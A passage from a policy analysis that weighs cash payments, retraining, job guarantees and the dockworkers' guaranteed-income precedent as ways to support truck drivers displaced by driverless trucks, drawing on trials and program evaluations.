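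The researchers would need tax records that include self-employment, because many displaced truckers would become contractors. They would also need large groups. If drivers' yearly earnings have a standard deviation of $25,000, comparing 2,000 drivers who receive cash with 2,000 who don't would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about $2,200 a year. Randomizing by region would require more drivers. Paying 2,000 people for ten years would cost $240 million, about half the total paid out by all 122 American pilot programs.

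Even this trial would leave out the taxes that fund a UBI, and it would pay only drivers, not everyone in town. If researchers waited for mass layoffs before starting, the results would come too late for most drivers who needed help. They could begin sooner with truckers whose employers had gone bankrupt, but many of those drivers could still move to another trucking company.

### What $12,000 would do for the example driver

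If the example driver received $12,000 a year after displacement and, like the people in these trials, paid no new tax, the driver's income would depend on how much the cash reduced work. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients' own earnings and other income fell by about 16 cents for each dollar of cash.

| Driver's response to the cash | Wages | Wages plus cash | Shortfall from $57,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
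| Works as much as before | $43,000 | $55,000 | $2,000 |
| Earns 16 cents less per dollar of cash | $41,080 | $53,080 | $3,920 |
| Earns 52 cents less, like lottery winners | $36,760 | $48,760 | $8,240 |

A middle-aged driver would probably fall between the first two rows, because the older OpenResearch participants changed their work so little. The third row is more plausible for someone near retirement who expects the payments to continue for life. In all three cases, the cash replaces a good part of the lost income, and the driver chooses whether to take some of its value as free time.

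The cash would help less during a long spell without work. Over six months, the driver would receive $6,000 but miss $21,500 in wages from the new job. An owner-operator who still owed $40,000 after selling a truck would need 40 months of payments to pay off the debt.

Nothing in the trials suggests that the driver would end up with a better-paid job or a new trade. Three years of payments would total $36,000, about a third of the $105,000 loss in the middle ten-year estimate. If the payments then stopped, the driver would still be earning about $11,700 less in the fourth year than in the old job.

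## Judging retraining for drivers

Retraining could end the need for payments by restoring the example driver's old wage. To do that, a program must reach the driver, replace enough income for them to finish the course, teach a skill that local employers want, and lead to a job that pays about $57,000. American programs have lost people at each of these steps.

### Where programs lose people

Most federal retraining operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), a 2014 law that funds local job centers. The centers mainly help people look for work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that only about 5 percent of participants receive any training. About 200,000 people a year get training vouchers, which average $2,500. They have to choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable data on results.

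Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, offered much more, including courses lasting two years or longer. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) report in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that only about half of eligible workers used any of its main benefits, and about half of those took a course that the program paid for. Of the trainees who learned an occupation and had a job in the fourth year, 37 percent were working in that occupation. So out of 100 eligible workers, about 25 trained and at most nine ended up in the work they had trained for. That is still higher than Yang's estimate that retraining helps 1 to 2 percent of displaced workers, partly because he counted people who were not eligible for any program.

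In Clarion, Pennsylvania, the bottle maker Owens-Illinois closed a plant, and the government approved all the plant's workers for TAA. Six years later, according to the National Skills Coalition, about 35 of them had gone back to college or completed vocational school, including some who had trained as truck drivers.

Lost income is one reason to skip a course. Under TAA, full-time students could draw weekly payments equal to their unemployment benefits for up to 117 weeks, counting the benefits themselves. If these payments replaced half the example driver's old wage, they would come to $28,500 a year. The driver would still be giving up $14,500 a year by not taking the $43,000 delivery job. State caps on benefits could make the sacrifice much larger. Between 2001 and 2016 the median payment was about $15,000 a year, according to Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

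Weak local demand for workers is a particular problem for truckers because so many live in rural areas. Among the regional features Jacobs and Canedy tested, population density best predicted success in WIOA programs, followed by the unemployment rate. A good course in air-conditioning repair is of little use if the nearest employer with a vacancy is 90 miles away.

### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

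Before workers could get TAA, they, their union, their employer or a state job center had to file a petition, and investigators at the Department of Labor then decided whether imports or moving work abroad had caused the layoffs. Approval covered everyone who lost a job at that workplace during a period of about three years. Until 2009, only workers who produced goods could qualify.

The two main evaluations of the program reached nearly opposite conclusions. D'Amico and Schochet summarized the official one, which the research firm Mathematica helped carry out. The evaluators compared TAA participants, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with people who claimed unemployment benefits but were not eligible for TAA. They matched the two groups on age, schooling, earlier pay, years in the job and local area.

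Participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education and training as the comparison group, yet they earned $3,300 less in the fourth year. When the evaluators compared them only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, their earnings were about the same. Older participants had not caught up by the end. The program cost society $53,802 more per participant than it returned, and participants bore about half of that loss, mostly because they spent so long out of work.

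Hyman found a much more favorable result. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators mainly by workload, and some investigators approved far more than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance. Hyman linked the petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers and used the differences in investigators' leniency to estimate the effect of approval.

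Approved workers earned an average of $10,256 more a year from the second to the tenth year after the decision. They had averaged $26,880 a year before the layoff. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more. The advantage was largest soon after training and had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman puts the total gain over ten years at about $50,000, much less than nine years at $10,256 would produce, because workers gave up about $10,000 while training and the yearly average probably gives extra weight to the better early years.

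The evaluations could disagree because of who enrolls. A laid-off worker with a good job offer has no reason to start a two-year course. Those who do enroll may have worse prospects in ways that no record shows, and in a matched comparison their low earnings would then look like an effect of the program. Hyman avoids this problem because the workers did not choose their investigator. His comparison also stays within industries, whereas some of Mathematica's comparison group may have come from industries that were still hiring.

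Timing also made the program look worse in the Mathematica evaluation. About half of the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession began, while many people in the comparison group had gone back to work before it. Hyman's longer follow-up matters less than it might seem, because the largest gains he found came in the early years, when Mathematica's participants were still behind the comparison group or only level with it.

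The $53,802 also reflects more than the effect of training, because about half of Mathematica's participants drew the weekly payments without taking a TAA-funded course. Those participants did worse than the trainees.

Hyman's estimate seems too large. It measures the effect of being approved for TAA, but he cites evidence that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took part. If the whole gain went to them, each would have earned at least $22,000 a year more, nearly doubling their old pay, which few courses of any kind achieve. The finding that TAA raised earnings is therefore more believable than the size of the increase. Even with an increase that large, Hyman estimates that the program's return to society was between zero and 9.1 percent a year, depending on how much the taxes that fund it harm the economy.

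The example driver would also have more to lose than most of these workers. A wage of $57,000 today is worth about $40,000 in the 2010 dollars that Hyman uses, roughly 50% more than the workers in his study had earned.

A trucker laid off today cannot use TAA. The program began a phased termination on July 1, 2022, under a law Congress passed in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The U.S. Department of Labor can no longer approve petitions or help anyone who lost a job after June 30, 2022. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting decisions the department had no power to make (United Steelworkers, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, 2024). The *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from March 2026, would change the rules for petitions and eligibility.

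Reviving TAA would not be enough, because it covered jobs lost to foreign trade, not to driverless trucks. The Century Foundation has proposed extending it to jobs lost to technology and having the Department of Labor keep a list of affected occupations. Long-haul trucking would be easy to list, but roadside workers would be much harder to cover.

### Training people to drive trucks

Jacobs and Canedy studied whether federal programs move people out of jobs that machines can do. They analyzed about 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023, each covering one person's time in a program, and compared participants' jobs before and after. Their index gives equal weight to the change in pay and the change in how routine the work is, since earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine tasks. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 means no change.

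The median score was 0.01. About 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. Those who received training did slightly better, with 61 percent scoring above zero compared with 58 percent of the others. Three-quarters of the trainees earned more than before, but fewer than four in ten moved into less routine work.

Even the pay gains may have little to do with the courses. Trainees had previously earned about half as much as other participants, and people often enter training just after an unusually bad spell, so many would have recovered anyway. The example driver starts from a good wage and can't expect a similar recovery. The driver's age is another disadvantage, since the median trainee was 30. Among all participants, the share with a positive score fell from 65 percent of those in their early twenties to 55 percent in their late forties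 and 47 percent in their early sixties.

These results describe participants' outcomes but do not establish whether training caused them. Only about 1 percent of the records had enough information on pay and occupation to calculate a score. People who found no job afterward had no score, so outcomes across all participants were probably worse.

The most awkward finding for truckers is that heavy-truck driving was by far the most common occupation after training, with 16.1 percent of trainees. Registered nursing was second with 5.2 percent. The index measures routine work, not exposure to driverless vehicles, so a cashier who becomes a long-haul trucker can count as a success.

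A program built for displaced drivers would provide better evidence than any of this, but there appear to be no published results for drivers who lost their work to automation. In trucking, too few drivers have lost work this way so far to study. Programs in Wuhan and San Francisco, where robotaxis already compete with human drivers, could provide results sooner if they admitted drivers who had lost fares but not their jobs.

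### The strongest evidence for training

Evaluations from other countries are more encouraging, especially those that follow people for longer. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 207 studies of training, job-search help and subsidized employment. Within a year of finishing, participants were typically 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to be working. After more than two years the effect was 5 to 12 points, and training was among the programs that improved most. That supports the complaint that Mathematica stopped counting too early. However, the effects were smaller for older workers, and only 57 of the 857 estimates came from the United States. The employment estimates also don't measure whether the jobs paid $57,000.

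The strongest American evidence comes from sectoral programs, which train people for a particular industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of these programs and found lasting earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. The programs screen applicants, teach a trade and general workplace skills, and help with practical problems that might stop people from finishing. They raised earnings mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries.

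These trainees typically had no college degree, according to MIT News, so they resemble truckers in schooling but not in pay. The programs served low-wage workers, and the three in Public/Private Ventures' *Tuning in to Local Labor Markets* were for low-income, disadvantaged people. A 34 percent gain adds $6,800 to a wage of $20,000. The example driver needs a 33 percent gain on $43,000, nearly the best result in the trials, from a much higher starting wage. Programs that screen for the applicants most likely to succeed in a new industry may also admit few 55-year-olds who have spent their careers alone in a cab.

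The trainees closest to the driver in pay are those in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025). They had earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, almost exactly the driver's old wage. The researchers matched about 108,000 trainees in federal programs with similar people who had received only help with job search. Trainees whose old jobs were highly exposed to AI (AI could do many of the tasks) earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Trainees from less exposed jobs gained nearly $2,000 per quarter.

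Truckers would probably be in the less exposed group, because the exposure scores mostly reflect mental tasks. The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists movers, packagers and "industrial truck drivers," who are probably forklift operators, among the least exposed trainees. A gain of nearly $2,000 a quarter, or about $11,000 a year in today's money, would recover roughly four-fifths of the driver's $14,000 loss.

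That is the best result for retraining in any study of workers with similar pay, but it covers only the first three quarters after the program and only people who had earnings in all of them. Most of the gain also came from recent years, when employers were unusually short of workers. Jobs would be harder to find in a region where companies had just laid off thousands of truckers, and if many of them took the same course, they could push down wages in the new occupation. But Card and colleagues found that programs tend to work better in recessions, so economists have not settled how much a weak labor market matters.

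### Whether the next job would last

Critics of retraining object that AI may take over the new job too. The history of TAA partly supports them. From 2001 to 2007, trainees most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Software has since taken over much of the work in the first three occupations, but hospitals and nursing homes still need medical assistants and nursing aides.

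The fading gains in Hyman's study may have the same cause. The gains did not fade in states where training lasted longer, and he concludes that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. But the trained workers' advantage would also have disappeared if untrained workers had caught up. Either way, ten years of gains would cover much of the time a 49-year-old driver has left before retirement.

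Workers have so far been able to move into jobs less exposed to AI. Trainees who aimed for highly exposed jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than AI-exposed trainees as a whole. In a revised version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues report that returns for people leaving exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024, mostly because they moved into less exposed work.

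Those data end in 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. If it eliminates many office jobs, former clerks will compete with former truckers for places in nursing and repair courses. Physical work is not permanently safe either, as driverless trucks show. These risks are a weak reason to take the delivery job instead of a course, because machines may eventually do deliveries too. They are a better reason to avoid long courses and to have some form of help that does not depend on finding another job.

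### What would restore the $14,000

Without retraining, the driver loses $105,000 over ten years in the middle estimate, where pay in the delivery job slowly improves. The table shows the loss if the driver takes a free course and then finds a job at a steady wage. The benefits replace half of the driver's old $57,000 wage.

| Course | Ten-year loss if the new job pays $57,000 | Ten-year loss if it pays $50,000 |
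|---|---|---|
| Six months, with benefits | $14,250 | $80,750 |
| Six months, no benefits | $28,500 | $95,000 |
| Two years, with benefits | $57,000 | $113,000 |
| Two years, no benefits | $114,000 | $170,000 |

Over ten years, a two-year course without income support leaves the driver worse off than delivering parcels, even if the course leads to a job that pays as much as the old one. With support, the driver comes out ahead if the new job pays $57,000, but not if it pays $50,000. A younger driver would have more years to recover the cost.

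The driver also has to allow for the chance that the course doesn't lead to a better job. Suppose it leads either to a $57,000 job or to the delivery job the driver could have taken at the start. With benefits, a two-year course then needs to succeed about 47 percent of the time to leave the average driver better off. A six-month course needs to succeed only about 11 percent of the time, because the driver loses little money if it fails. But it is hard to find a six-month course that can raise a wage by a third.

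An apprenticeship could avoid the trade-off, because apprentices earn a wage while they learn. If it paid $43,000 from the start, the driver would give up almost nothing by trying it. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 71 percent of apprentices had a positive score, compared with 59 percent of people in ordinary occupational courses. However, employers probably choose the most promising applicants as apprentices. Apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of WIOA training in 2023–24.

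## Judging a job guarantee for drivers

An apprentice needs an employer who is willing to hire. Under a job guarantee, the government is that employer. It sets the wage and benefits and hires every eligible person who applies. Enrollment and spending rise without any new law when private employers cut jobs, and people leave the program when those employers start hiring at better pay.

This automatic response suits truckers. Their job losses would probably be too small to trigger the dividend that Alex Bores proposed, but a guarantee would be open to the first driver who lost a job.

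### An American plan and its cost

*The Federal Job Guarantee* (Paul, Darity and Hamilton, 2018), a report for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, sets out a full American version of a job guarantee. A National Investment Employment Corps would offer every adult American a job with health benefits and full-time pay of at least $24,600 a year, or $11.83 an hour, which was roughly the poverty line for a family of four. Prices have risen by about a third since then, so the same wage would be about $33,000 today, close to the $31,200 that full-time work at $15 an hour pays. The Levy Economics Institute (2018), a research organization at Bard College, proposed a similar program for anyone ready and willing to work.

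Paul and colleagues expected 10.7 million people to enroll, according to Common Dreams (2019), a progressive news site. Dissent's *The Federal Job Guarantee*, an essay by one of Darity's collaborators, puts the average cost per job at about $50,000, including pay. Together these figures imply $535 billion a year, or about $710 billion at today's prices, which is a little over a fifth of the gross cost of a $12,000 UBI. But the guarantee would employ only about one adult in 25, and each job would cost more than five times as much as one person's UBI.

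### The example driver at $15 an hour

At $15 an hour, a guaranteed job would pay the example driver $11,800 a year less than the $43,000 delivery job. A driver who can get the delivery job would not need the guarantee. It would help only if no such job exists or if too many other truckers are applying for it.

Even then, the guarantee would not help much at first. Over six months without work, the driver would miss $21,500 in delivery wages, and the guarantee would pay $15,600. Unemployment insurance at half the old wage would pay $14,250 and leave the driver's days free for a job search. Many drivers would sensibly draw unemployment benefits first and join the guarantee when the benefits ran out, unless a state cap made them much smaller.

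The guarantee would most help a driver who never found another private job. Ten years of pay at $31,200 a year would cut that driver's loss from $570,000 to $258,000. If one driver in ten never works again, as in the earlier example, the guarantee would reduce the average loss from about $152,000 to $120,000, and that one driver would receive the whole benefit. The most relevant trials are therefore those that enrolled the long-term unemployed.

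### The trial in Marienthal

In October 2020, the public employment service of Lower Austria began guaranteeing a job to every resident of the small town of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The town includes Marienthal, where researchers studied mass unemployment in the 1930s.

Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 participants by age, schooling, health, benefits and work history, then randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. The first group began about eight weeks of training in October and started work in December, and the second group followed four months later. In February 2021 the researchers could compare people who had started work with similar people who were still waiting.

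Participants earned the minimum that collective agreements set for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, which was less than half the town's average wage. Over the whole program, 80 people found jobs. A new social enterprise employed 45 of them, mostly in carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation, while 22 took ordinary jobs with a wage subsidy and 13 found ordinary jobs without one. Everyone who finished the training and received an offer accepted it.

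By February the first group had been employed on 53 percent of days, compared with 6 percent for the second. The first group's members had €1,280 a month to live on instead of €888, and they scored about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale of well-being. Anxiety, depression and physical health showed no clear change, but only about 40 people answered these questions, so the trial could detect only large effects.

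Kasy and Lehner also followed similar jobless people in nearby towns. Over three and a half years, participants worked 771 days on average and the others worked 216. Subsidized jobs accounted for most of the difference. Participants also spent slightly more days in unsubsidized jobs, 198 compared with 169, so the guarantee did not keep people from finding ordinary work, though it led few of them to it.

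To check whether the job guarantee harmed other residents, the researchers compared Gramatneusiedl with a synthetic control, a weighted average of similar towns that had matched its unemployment rate over the previous decade. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 percent of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment did not systematically rise. If every guaranteed job had displaced another worker, short-term unemployment would have risen from about 3 to 4.5 percent. The researchers could have detected a rise that large, but they might have missed displacement on a smaller scale.

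The program raised public spending per participant by only 28 percent, from €850 to €1,092 a month, because the wages largely replaced benefits. An American program would save much less on benefits, because a trucker who has been jobless for two years has usually run out of unemployment insurance and may be costing the government very little. Nearly the whole wage would be new spending.

The participants' average age was about 45, close to that of truckers, but they had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years. One exception was Johann G., who was 65 and had worked for 38 years at a local chemical company until it closed. He did renovation work under the guarantee and then found a warehouse job at a recycling company. An older trucker might follow a similar path.

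### France and India

France has run a larger program since 2016. In 85 areas, each a city neighborhood or a few villages, specially created companies offer permanent jobs to people who have long been out of work. The jobs pay the minimum wage, and workers choose their hours. About 4,300 people hold these jobs, according to Mediatico's *Victoire pour Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026).

The official evaluation, *Vers une garantie d'emploi ?* (Comité scientifique TZCLD, 2025), found that joining a company raised a person's chance of being employed by 74 percentage points over the first two years. The evaluators call this effect largely mechanical, since the companies hire people who would otherwise have no job. Other residents' employment and wages did not change significantly. Each full-time job cost €26,600 a year, plus €6,200 to start. The government recovered only about half of the annual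 cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefits. This contradicts the founders' argument that long-term unemployment already costs the public more than a subsidized job does.

Few participants move on to other work. Jany-Catrice and Vatan (2026), in *Territoire zéro chômeur de longue durée*, report that only 30 percent of those who left worked even one day in the following six months. The official evaluators recommended the jobs as a last resort, particularly for people near the end of their careers. Such a job could suit a 62-year-old trucker in a town with few employers, but a 45-year-old could spend two decades on the minimum wage.

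In November 2026 the National Assembly voted 258 to 3 to make the program permanent, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Le Média Social's *Territoires zéro chômeur* (2026). The law does not give everyone in France a right to a job. Local authorities decide whether to take part, and Mediatico reports that the law freezes approvals of new areas until 2029.

India gives rural households a legal right to work, but only for part of the year. Lehner (2026) writes in *What Do Unemployed Workers Want* that India's rural job guarantee has employed between 5 and 100 million people a year since 2006. A new law replaced that program on July 1, 2026, and raised the guarantee from 100 to 125 days of unskilled manual work per household. If officials don't provide work within 15 days, the state government must pay an allowance of at least a quarter of the wage for the first 30 days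 and half after that, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). States must suspend the work during sowing and harvest so that farmers can find labor.

The new law may weaken the guarantee despite the extra days. Funding used to follow the demand for work, but the central government will now allocate a set amount to each state, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. If many people lose their jobs at once, applications will rise, but the central allocation may not rise with them. An American guarantee with a fixed budget would have the same problem if automation put many truckers out of work at once.

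### What work supplies besides pay

Marie Jahoda, one of the researchers who studied Marienthal in the 1930s, argued that people need more from a job than pay. A job structures the day, brings contact with other people, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognized place in society and keeps them active. If Jahoda was right, a jobless driver would be better off earning a wage than receiving a check for the same amount.

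The Marienthal trial supports part of this. Participants felt more recognized by others. Their sense of daily structure, social contact and shared purpose also improved, but by amounts that could be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner nevertheless list all of these among the program's large benefits. Participants had about €390 a month more than the people still waiting, and no group received the same amount as cash, so the trial cannot fully separate the value of the work from the value of the money.

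*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) reports an experiment that compared work with cash in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some refugees were randomly offered paid work, and others were offered about the same amount of money with no work. The work improved mental well-being considerably more than the cash did, and two-thirds of the workers said they would do it without pay. But the refugees had very little else to do, and most American truckers have more ways to fill a day. Cash can also improve well-being, as it did in the German trial, though in the OpenResearch trial the improvement faded after a year. The gains from Marienthal's job guarantee lasted into the second year.

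The quality of the job matters too. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, but researchers attribute this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Of these, a guaranteed job at $15 an hour would offer only security.

A long-haul driver may spend weeks alone in a cab, so a guaranteed job on a local work crew could provide more company than driving did. But a delivery job also structures the day and brings contact with people, so Jahoda's argument supports a guarantee over cash only for drivers who would otherwise not work. Lehner found more support among unemployed Austrians for guaranteed jobs than for guaranteed income, though most supported both.

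### Finding the work and the supervisors

The economist Dean Baker objects that the American proposals are too big to run. According to Common Dreams, the federal government employs only 2.2 million people outside the postal service, and Paul and colleagues' program would be nearly five times that size. Local governments and charities could employ many of the participants, as they do in France. But French areas typically needed three or four years to prepare, and their companies could rarely take more than about a hundred workers, even where several hundred people had volunteered.

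Finding useful work is harder because the French companies are not allowed to compete with local businesses. Their sales are less than €5,000 a year per full-time worker. The official evaluators take this as a sign that the companies are no threat to other firms, but it also suggests that customers put a low value on much of the work. Sales figures leave out some benefits, such as cheap food for poor neighborhoods. When the program's managers pressed the companies to sell more, some gave up market gardening to work as subcontractors for large firms.

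Truckers have a skill that communities need, and a job guarantee could train them to replace some of the many school-bus drivers who leave every year. But if the federal government supplied drivers for free, school districts would have little reason to pay their own, and the guarantee would replace ordinary jobs.

Supervision is another weak point. Jany-Catrice and Vatan describe too few supervisors, little support for them, high turnover, and some workers with no real work. With one supervisor for every 15 participants, the American plan would need more than 700,000 supervisors, equal to about a third of the current federal workforce. Truckers might need less supervision than the French workers, many of whom have disabilities or serious health problems. Wage subsidies also reduce the need for public supervisors, because a private employer supervises the worker. The Hamilton Project (2019),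 a US economic policy group, describes subsidies limited to workers in particular places, which could suit towns that depend on truckers.

### Private employers and a higher wage

The trials offer little sign that guaranteed jobs draw workers away from private employers. The French and Austrian evaluators found no such effect, and Kasy and Lehner cite a study of improvements to India's program that also found none. But the European programs paid low wages to people whom employers were not hiring. State jobs that pay better than private ones can keep people out of private work. Many young people in the Gulf states stay unemployed while they wait for a government post, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*.

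Supporters want a job guarantee to compete with bad jobs, and that competition could help even truckers who never enroll. Viscelli expected work at the transfer hubs to resemble that of port drivers, most of whom earned under $9.50 an hour before taxes. At around the same time, Paul and colleagues proposed a job guarantee paying $11.83 an hour. With such a guarantee, hub operators would have to pay more or lose drivers.

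A higher guaranteed wage would do more for the example driver, but it would also attract people who already have jobs.

| Guaranteed wage | Full-time pay | Drivers who could gain by joining | Pay per million participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15.00 an hour | $31,200 | Mainly those with no other job | $31 billion |
| $20.67 an hour | $43,000 | Also about half of delivery drivers and a tenth of truckers | $43 billion |
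| $27.40 an hour | $57,000 | Also most other delivery drivers and nearly half of truckers | $57 billion |

Only the highest wage would make up the driver's $14,000 loss, but it would give nearly half the truckers still working a reason to quit. The middle wage would pay no more than the delivery job, though it would protect a driver who could not get delivery work.

Higher take-up would add more to the cost than the raises. The Levy Economics Institute's economists expected at most 15 million participants, earning an average of $15 an hour. Their full-time pay would total $468 billion a year. If raising the wage to $20.67 attracted another 10 million people, the total would rise by $607 billion, with $177 billion going to raises for the original participants and $430 billion to the newcomers. Private employers could keep some of those workers by raising pay, and then customers or owners would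 bear part of the cost.

### If machines can do most jobs

India's job guarantee law preserves work that machines could do by requiring its projects to use manual labor and avoid labor-displacing machines as far as practicable. A government could similarly keep truckers employed by banning driverless trucks. But paying people to dig by hand what an excavator could dig in an hour is close to giving them cash on the condition that they turn up.

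Supporters can reply that people will still want other people to do some things. Marienthal's participants, for example, looked after children and helped elderly residents. But pointless work might not provide the benefits Jahoda identified. Researchers at the University of Vienna who interviewed the participants concluded that the program's good effects depended on purposeful work.

There is probably enough such work for a few hundred thousand truckers, but finding enough would be much harder if automation spread across the economy. If 6 percent of the labor force lost their jobs and all joined the guarantee, it would cost about $680 billion a year more at today's prices, compared with $122 billion for the negative income tax that stops at earnings of $24,000. The government would also have to find useful tasks for another 10.2 million people.

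## Paying only the workers who are displaced

Giving displaced workers money avoids the need to find useful tasks for them, and limiting the payments to these workers keeps the total cost small. American dockworkers won such a payment, the Guaranteed Annual Income, in the 1960s, when shipping companies began packing cargo in metal containers that a crane could lift off a ship in one piece. It is the closest precedent in transport for compensating truckers.

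### The dockworkers' guaranteed income

Before containers, gangs of 20 men loaded and unloaded ships largely by hand. New York's port employers wanted smaller gangs, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union, wanted a guaranteed wage in return. About 60,000 members on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 1964. A court ordered them back to work, but they voted down the deal that followed and struck again in January 1965. New York's dockworkers accepted the deal in a second vote.

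The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972) gives the terms. Gangs shrank to 18 men in April 1966 and 17 in October 1967. In exchange, New York employers guaranteed 1,600 hours of pay a year to anyone they had paid for at least 700 hours the year before. Time's *They'd Rather Strike Than Work* put the guarantee at $5,800. If a man's earnings fell short, the employers made up the difference, minus holiday pay, vacation pay and unemployment benefits. They deducted eight hours from the guarantee for each day he refused work or didn't report. Despite its name, the guarantee had a work requirement, unlike the cash in the OpenResearch trial.

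After another strike, New York raised the guarantee in April 1969 to 2,080 hours a year, which is full-time work. Philadelphia and Baltimore settled on 1,800 hours. The example driver would receive about $43,800 a year without working under the 1966 terms, slightly more than the delivery job pays, and the full $57,000 under New York's 1969 terms.

The union could have asked for a share of each man's previous earnings instead. In *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance*, DiFazio (1981) studied Brooklyn dockworkers who drew the guarantee and interviewed Anthony Scotto, the head of their local. Scotto had argued for a fixed number of hours because 75 percent of a bad year's pay might be very little. Platform drivers would face the same problem if a program based their compensation on earnings that robotaxis had already reduced.

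Employers financed the guarantee through an assessment that their association collected. There appears to be no published total for its cost or official count of recipients, but the hours worked in the port allow a rough estimate. In 1976, according to union figures that DiFazio cites, 12,000 men worked 22 million hours in New York and New Jersey. If all of them had been entitled to 2,080 hours, the employers would have owed pay for about 25 million. The difference of 3 million hours is equivalent to about 1,400 men being idle all year. One dockworker told DiFazio that 2,000 men drew the guarantee "on and off," which is consistent with that estimate.

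The guarantee was affordable partly because it left out casual workers. In the 1950s the port had 48,000 men, who averaged fewer than 1,000 hours a year. By 1976 the workforce had fallen by three-quarters, but total hours had fallen by only about half. Many of the men no longer on the docks had worked there for extra money and could not meet the 700-hour rule. A similar rule today would exclude many part-time platform drivers.

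### Disputes over abuse and a slow end

The Waterfront Commission, an agency that New York and New Jersey set up in 1953 to fight crime on the docks, thought the guarantee covered too many people. It wrote in its *Annual Report 2011–2012* that a wave of new workers joined just before the guarantee began and then collected pay for doing nothing. The commission and the union had been enemies for decades, so the commission's account is not neutral, but employers evidently had similar worries. Boston's 1969 agreement excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968, and docked up to four days' pay from men who repeatedly refused work.

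Some recipients disliked the arrangement too. One told DiFazio that it "took the pride away from a lot of the men," and another said they were losing their skills and their friendships. But DiFazio found that the men did not become apathetic, and that their social life moved from the piers to the hiring hall and the neighborhood. This is some evidence against Jahoda's view that people need a job for more than its pay. However, these men kept their status as dockworkers and had old workmates in the same position, while a laid-off trucker in a small town might have neither.

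The guarantee lasted more than forty years. It was still in the New York Shipping Association and International Longshoremen's Association's *Collective Bargaining Agreement* (2004), which ran until September 2010. Under that agreement, a worker's payments stopped once wages and benefits together reached 1,900 hours' pay, or $51,300 at the top hourly rate of $27 when the contract began. Recipients had to fill any vacancy in the port, and a joint board had to hold down the cost of the guarantee and eventually reduce it. By 2012 the Waterfront Commission wrote of the guarantee in the past tense, and the port had about 3,200 dockworkers, down from more than 35,000 fifty years earlier.

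West Coast dockworkers have a similar plan that was still operating in 2024. The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents employers there, lists a guarantee of $2,194 to $2,426 a week for dockworkers in the most senior class who qualify and cannot get a full week's work.

### Royalties and a ban on machines

East Coast dockworkers also won a share of the revenue from containers. In 1960 arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 per ton of containerized cargo, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers. According to Owen's *Opinion and Order*, a federal court ruling, a fund set up after bargaining in 1968 was meant to compensate dockworkers for lost work.

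The royalty now goes mostly to people who still have jobs. The Waterfront Commission describes it as a year-end bonus, and reports federal indictments alleging that union officials and others took a cut of it for the Genovese crime family. Separately, the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* reports that special pay deals at the port gave more than 590 people over $147 million in salaries that the union contract did not require. A tax on machines need not lead to corruption, but a fund for displaced workers needs rules that stop the remaining workforce from taking it over as the displaced retire.

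In its latest contract, the ILA chose to keep some machines out altogether. The contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports until September 30, 2030, and raises pay by 62 percent, according to Chirls's *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It followed a three-day strike in October 2024, and nearly 99 percent of voting members approved it in 2025. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that the contract keeps an existing ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction." Employers may add partly automated cranes if they create one job for each crane. In New Jersey, those jobs will be in maintenance. The contract also restores royalties on all tonnage. Employers had been keeping half of the money above a limit.

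The ban protects jobs directly, so nobody has to work out who lost what, but it gives up the savings that could have paid for compensation. *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?* (Bowman, 2025) points out that shipping companies bear the higher labor costs and will realistically pass them on to their customers. Under the 1965 deal, dockworkers let employers save labor in return for a share of the gains, which is closer to what advocates of cash transfers want for truckers.

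### Wage insurance

The guarantee replaced every dollar of lost earnings, so each extra dollar a worker earned reduced his payment by a dollar. That is a serious flaw in a model for truckers. Wage insurance avoids it by covering only part of the loss, and only after the worker takes another job.

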